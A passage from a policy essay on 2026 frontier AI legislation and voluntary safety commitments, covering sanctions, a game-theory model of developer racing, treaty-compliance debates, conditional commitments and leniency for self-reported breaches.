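Several 2026 proposals describe what developers must do in more detail than what happens if they don't. The clearest example is OpenAI's June blueprint for federal legislation, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

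The table draws on Khan, Rasser, Sexton and Mynavi News.

| Proposal | Main duties | What the government could do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Evaluation before release, yearly audits, public reports | Recommend changes and impose "enforceable consequences" | What those consequences are |
| Rasser's agency (July) | Review before release | Restrict a model or require fixes | The penalty for skipping the review |
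| FRONTIER Act (July) | Outside verification of safety claims and procedures | Suspend or restrict a model, including during development | Who decides before release whether to block it |
| Amodei's principles (November) | Risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators, a waiting period | Halt release, training or internal use | The penalty for a missing assessment or for shutting out evaluators |

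OpenAI's approach avoids giving one government office a veto over new models, and publishing CAISI's findings could embarrass a developer that ignored them. But Khan points out that neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. As the blueprint stands, the evaluation would also be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

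The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give private verifiers 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk and let the commerce secretary act on the warning. Sexton sees a risk in developers paying their own verifiers, as companies do with other auditors. The secretary could also ignore a warning for political reasons.

Amodei's outline is stricter and would write his proposed waiting period into law. The power to halt training could deter a first breach, because a developer racing its competitors would lose time it could not easily recover. But Mowshowitz asks what would give the principles "teeth", and doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie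 Sanders would go much further than Amodei, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, whereas OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warns that Congress could override state laws before the federal system is ready to work. California's law specifies fines, though they are too small to deter a large developer. If Congress replaced those fines with "enforceable consequences" and left the details for later, a developer that broke its own safety framework might face no specific penalty until those details were settled.

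## Do sanctions discourage developers from making commitments?

Sanctions for breaking voluntary commitments may discourage some developers from making them, because a developer can't be sanctioned for breaking a commitment it never made. Suppose three developers each release a model without an outside test. The first had promised the test and is fined $986 million. The second had promised to test "as appropriate" and argues that a test wasn't appropriate. The third had made no promise, so it owes no fine. Other developers might decide to make vague promises or none at all.

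But the fine doesn't discourage every developer equally. In the earlier example, a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion gives up $247 million each time it waits 30 days for the test. If it intends to wait but has a 2% chance of forgetting the test, and a regulator would have a 25% chance of finding out, the fine costs it an average of about $5 million per release. A developer that planned to skip every test would pay an average of about $247 million per release. Sanctions therefore mostly discourage promises that developers don't intend to keep, and the public may be better off without those. The harder case is a developer that intends to run the tests this year but suspects that competition will make it want to stop.

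### A model of the choice to promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a prize, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a safe developer pays 1 and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. They share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The race takes about 100 rounds at the safe speed. The first to finish wins 10,000, and they split the prize if they finish together. However, unsafe development can end in a disaster that wipes out everything the unsafe developer has gained.

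Suppose the chance of disaster is 60%. Two safe developers each earn an average of 51 per round, which is 50 from half the prize plus 2 in income, minus a cost of 1. A developer that is unsafe while its rival is safe finishes alone after about 67 rounds. It earns 152.4 per round if there is no disaster, but the chance of that is only 40%, so it earns about 61 on average.

| | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
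|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| An unsafe developer earns | 61.0 | 30.8 |

Being unsafe pays better whatever the rival does, so both developers end up unsafe and earn 30.8 each, although both would prefer 51.

Han and colleagues then let each developer offer to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both offer it. If one developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can punish the violator by slowing it down. In the main example, the violator's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5. A developer that punishes its rival also slows itself. Nobody punishes a developer that never committed.

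Refusing to commit in order to avoid sanctions usually doesn't benefit a developer at this level of risk. Most of the developers that offer to commit are safe only towards rivals that have committed too. If one developer refuses, the other also races unsafely, and both earn 30.8 instead of 51. The refuser loses because it doesn't get its rival's promise in return. Punishment is needed only to stop developers from committing and then cheating.

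At a 20% chance of disaster, two unsafe developers would earn 61.6 each because they would reach the prize sooner. Both do better by refusing to commit, and Han and colleagues count this as a good outcome. An institution that punished all unsafe development could push both developers to be safe and cut their earnings by about 17%, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns more.

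| Chance of disaster | Best for the two developers | When all unsafe development is punishable | When only broken commitments are punishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 33% | Both unsafe | Too much safe development, if punishment is cheap and strong | Most refuse to commit and are openly unsafe |
| About 33% to 78% | Both safe | Too much unsafe development, if punishment is costly | Unsafe development is less common |
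| Above about 78% | Both safe | Most are safe | Most are safe |

A regulator that punishes only broken commitments also doesn't need to know the true risk, which is hard to estimate for a new technology. This approach still depends on effective punishment, and when punishing is costly, some developers make commitments and then break them.

The model is a poor guide to how much risk society should accept, because its disasters harm only the developers in the race. Suppose an unsafe race carried a 20% risk of a single disaster that would strike both developers and harm outsiders. The race would do more harm than good if the harm to outsiders exceeded about 7,000, which is less than the prize. For frontier AI, that harm could be far greater than the prize, so much of what counts as over-regulation in the model might be sensible caution.

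It also assumes that every breach comes to light, but the punishment is so severe that detection need not be certain. If a developer caught cheating earns nothing, a detection probability of about 16% is enough to make cheating unprofitable at the 60% risk. However, no existing AI law would make a developer forfeit the whole race.

Developers in the model also learn by copying the winners of many races, whereas there may be only one race to build the most powerful AI, with a handful of competitors. Most importantly, developers in the model can commit or refuse, but they can't commit vaguely or withdraw halfway through. The model therefore suggests how to discourage refusals, but not how to discourage vague commitments, such as a promise to test "as appropriate".

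### Do high compliance rates only show that promises are easy?

Scholars of international law had a similar argument in the 1990s. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that countries generally try to keep their treaties and seldom break them deliberately. They thought breaches often result from ambiguous wording, an inability to do what was promised, or the time a society or economy takes to change. They regarded military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. On this view, the best response to most breaches is to clarify the rules and help the country comply.

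In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that compliance may be high because most treaties require so little. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. Someone who only counted mistakes would conclude that rehearsals are useless. Likewise, a treaty that requires countries to do roughly what they would have done anyway needs hardly any enforcement. Downs and colleagues call such a treaty shallow, and one that requires a large change deep.

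They illustrated this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% would hold if cheating led to two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of the treaty, so deeper cuts need longer retaliation. Even if a single breach led to permanent retaliation by both countries, the deepest cut that would hold was about 37%.

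The same logic applies to fines for AI developers. California's fines are too small to make developers keep an expensive promise, so if they kept all their promises there, it might only be because the promises were shallow.

Some of the 2023 White House commitments seem to have been shallow. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* said when the companies signed that they might already be following most of the commitments. Wang and colleagues later suspected much the same of the first seven signatories.

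Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that countries can comply with a treaty that is too shallow to work. They give the example of the international whaling convention, whose members fully complied with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. They also accept that countries may settle for looser terms if they doubt that others will comply. In their view, a loose agreement can still be useful as a first step towards a stricter one. The move from the White House list to the stricter Seoul promises supports this view, but the weaker Accord of 2026 does not.

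In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford similarly defends weak early promises. He points out that airlines adopted safety standards voluntarily before governments turned them into law, and that a trial period shows regulators which rules work. But aviation had decades to make this transition, and he doubts there will be as much time for AI.

Both sides explain some of the breaches in AI. OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and in such a case a ruling on what the words mean would help more than a large fine. Lack of capacity is a less convincing excuse for a company with billions in revenue, except where the science doesn't exist yet. Downs and colleagues seem right that clarification and goodwill won't be enough when a promise would cost a developer $3 billion to keep, as with the model that needed a year's work. *The Role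 of Compliance in the Rule of Law* (Zaelke and Higdon, 2021) recommends combining approaches that change a party's incentives with ones that appeal to its sense of obligation.

### Have AI developers held back?

Lawyers have noticed the risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (17 November 2026) advised clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". The law firm expected the new Democratic majorities in Congress to examine AI companies' safety practices, and told companies to check that their commitments matched what they were telling legislators and regulators.

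This is evidence of what lawyers recommend rather than of what developers do. About two weeks later, developers agreed to a timetable for the Accord. Under its last step, companies "will aim to" hold a board meeting. A cautious lawyer might suggest that wording, but nobody has said publicly why the White House's statement used it.

Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice is the clearest case of a frontier developer declining a commitment. Kroet (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected to the "legal uncertainties" the Code created and to measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta did sign the Accord, which has no sanctions. Euronews drew the same contrast between the two systems in its headline *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

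Meta's objection to the Code seems to have been at least partly about its terms, not just about whether it could be enforced. Refusing the Code did not protect Meta from fines, because the AI Act applies to the company anyway. Meta has also joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug's Croatian report *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. That code is also linked to duties under the Act.

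Fear of sanctions does not explain xAI's choice very well either. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter, so the company must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. If xAI had mainly feared penalties for breaking safety promises, refusing that chapter would have made more sense.

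The other large developers that had signed the Code were still on the Commission's list in early September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine them. However, leaving the Code would not have removed their legal duties, so their staying is weak evidence of how they would react to fines for breaking a purely voluntary promise.

Developers may also have weakened the Code before they signed it. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, saying that model providers "obtained important concessions". Companies lobby against costly terms whether or not there are sanctions, so sanctions may not have caused the concessions.

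There is no good evidence yet that developers have made their own frameworks less specific to avoid sanctions. Zhu found that most changes to frameworks weakened or removed a commitment, but many of these came before any law penalised a breach. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pledge to pause. Wildeford describes a similar case at Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Developers evidently abandon promises even when breaking them carries no fine. Sanctions might make this more common, but it would be hard to separate their effect from that of competition.

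### Rewards for promising and duties for refusing

One way to encourage developers to commit is to reserve some benefits for those that do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on checking that signatories follow the Code, and it would treat a signatory that could not implement everything at once as acting in good faith. Companies that haven't signed face more paperwork and scrutiny. The labelling code offers signatories similar treatment, according to the Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*.

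These benefits probably save a company millions of dollars rather than billions. The $60 billion developer would not agree to a 30-day test that cost it $247 million in order to save $5 million in paperwork, unless it already planned to run the test or the law required it. Small benefits therefore lead developers to make shallow promises. Safe harbours could be worth much more to a developer, but they would also limit what injured people could recover.

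The benefit also needs to depend on what the developer promises, or developers will gain as much from a vague promise as from a precise one. The Code partly achieves this because every signatory accepts the same text. This gives developers less opportunity to write in loopholes, although they can still lobby for them during drafting.

Imposing duties on developers that refuse to make commitments works better, because they can't then avoid duties by refusing. The AI Act does this, but the American state laws only partly do, because a developer can mostly leave a promise it dislikes out of its framework.

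Legislators who don't want to require a test could instead require each developer to publish whether it promises one and, if not, why. British listed companies already have to follow a corporate governance code or explain why they haven't. Such a rule would cost a developer very little and would let customers compare its refusal with its competitors' promises. Han and colleagues warn against punishing all unpromised conduct, and this rule would avoid doing so.

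Negligence law may create another duty. Wildeford explains that courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with similar companies. If five developers routinely have outsiders test their models and a sixth does not, someone harmed by the sixth developer's model could cite the others' practice against it, even though it promised nothing. This makes refusing to commit legally riskier, but it also gives the industry a reason to keep its common practices modest.

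### Promises that start when rivals join

A developer may refuse to commit because it fears being the only one bound. Existing frameworks address this by letting a developer relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. A commitment could instead take effect only once enough rivals have made it too, as in the model by Han and colleagues. In their example, a developer that offers to commit but finds no partner gets the same payoff, 30.8, as one that refuses, so it loses almost nothing by offering.

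Treaties often take effect only once enough countries have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. Similarly, the six signatories of the Accord could each promise outside tests of every model, starting on the day the fifth of them signs the promise.

If the promise required all six developers to sign, any one of them could block it. If it required only five, the sixth could stay out and be first to market while the others waited for their tests. The Montreal Protocol limited trade with countries that stayed out, and this promise would probably need something similar, such as governments agreeing to buy only from developers that had joined. The developers would also need to check with competition authorities, which tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to delay their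 products.

Making a commitment conditional on competitors doing the same works best for commitments that would put a developer at a disadvantage if it acted alone, such as a pause. A developer can publish a safety report without falling behind, so it should not wait for its competitors to publish theirs.

### Leniency for developers that report themselves

An honest developer fears sanctions mainly because it might break a promise by accident. Regulators can reduce this fear by punishing self-reported breaches more lightly. For the developer with a 2% chance of forgetting a test, waiving the whole fine for such a breach would remove almost all of the $5 million average cost of promising.

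The discount for reporting a breach has to be large. Suppose a developer discovers that it forgot a test, and the fine is $986 million. If it stays silent, it has a 25% chance of paying, so its expected cost is about $247 million. It will report the breach only if doing so costs less than that, including the bad publicity and anything it has to repay. Halving the fine to $493 million would not be enough. In general, the reduced fine must be a smaller fraction of the full fine than the probability of detection, so regulators that detect fewer breaches have to offer larger discounts.

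The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of its fines for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they found themselves. It can still recover what they gained from the violation, which prevents a company from profiting by deliberately breaking a rule and then disclosing it. Nobody appears to have worked out a detailed scheme of this kind for frontier developers.

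Leniency has a mixed reputation in corporate crime. *A Very Special Regulatory Milestone* (Laufer, 2018) describes how American prosecutors began treating companies more leniently in the 1990s if they disclosed wrongdoing and cooperated. Laufer argues that the government mainly wanted evidence it would have struggled to get otherwise, and that no body of research supported the compliance measures it prescribed. AI regulators would have the same difficulty getting evidence, so they might reasonably offer leniency in exchange for it. But they should not assume that a developer with an impressive compliance department is keeping its promises.

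Leniency also works only if the sanction it reduces is serious. In a review of American environmental law, Rechtschaffen (2000) concluded that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions, though he also favoured more help for companies that want to comply. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a large developer would probably lose more from the bad publicity of a confession than it would gain from even a complete waiver.
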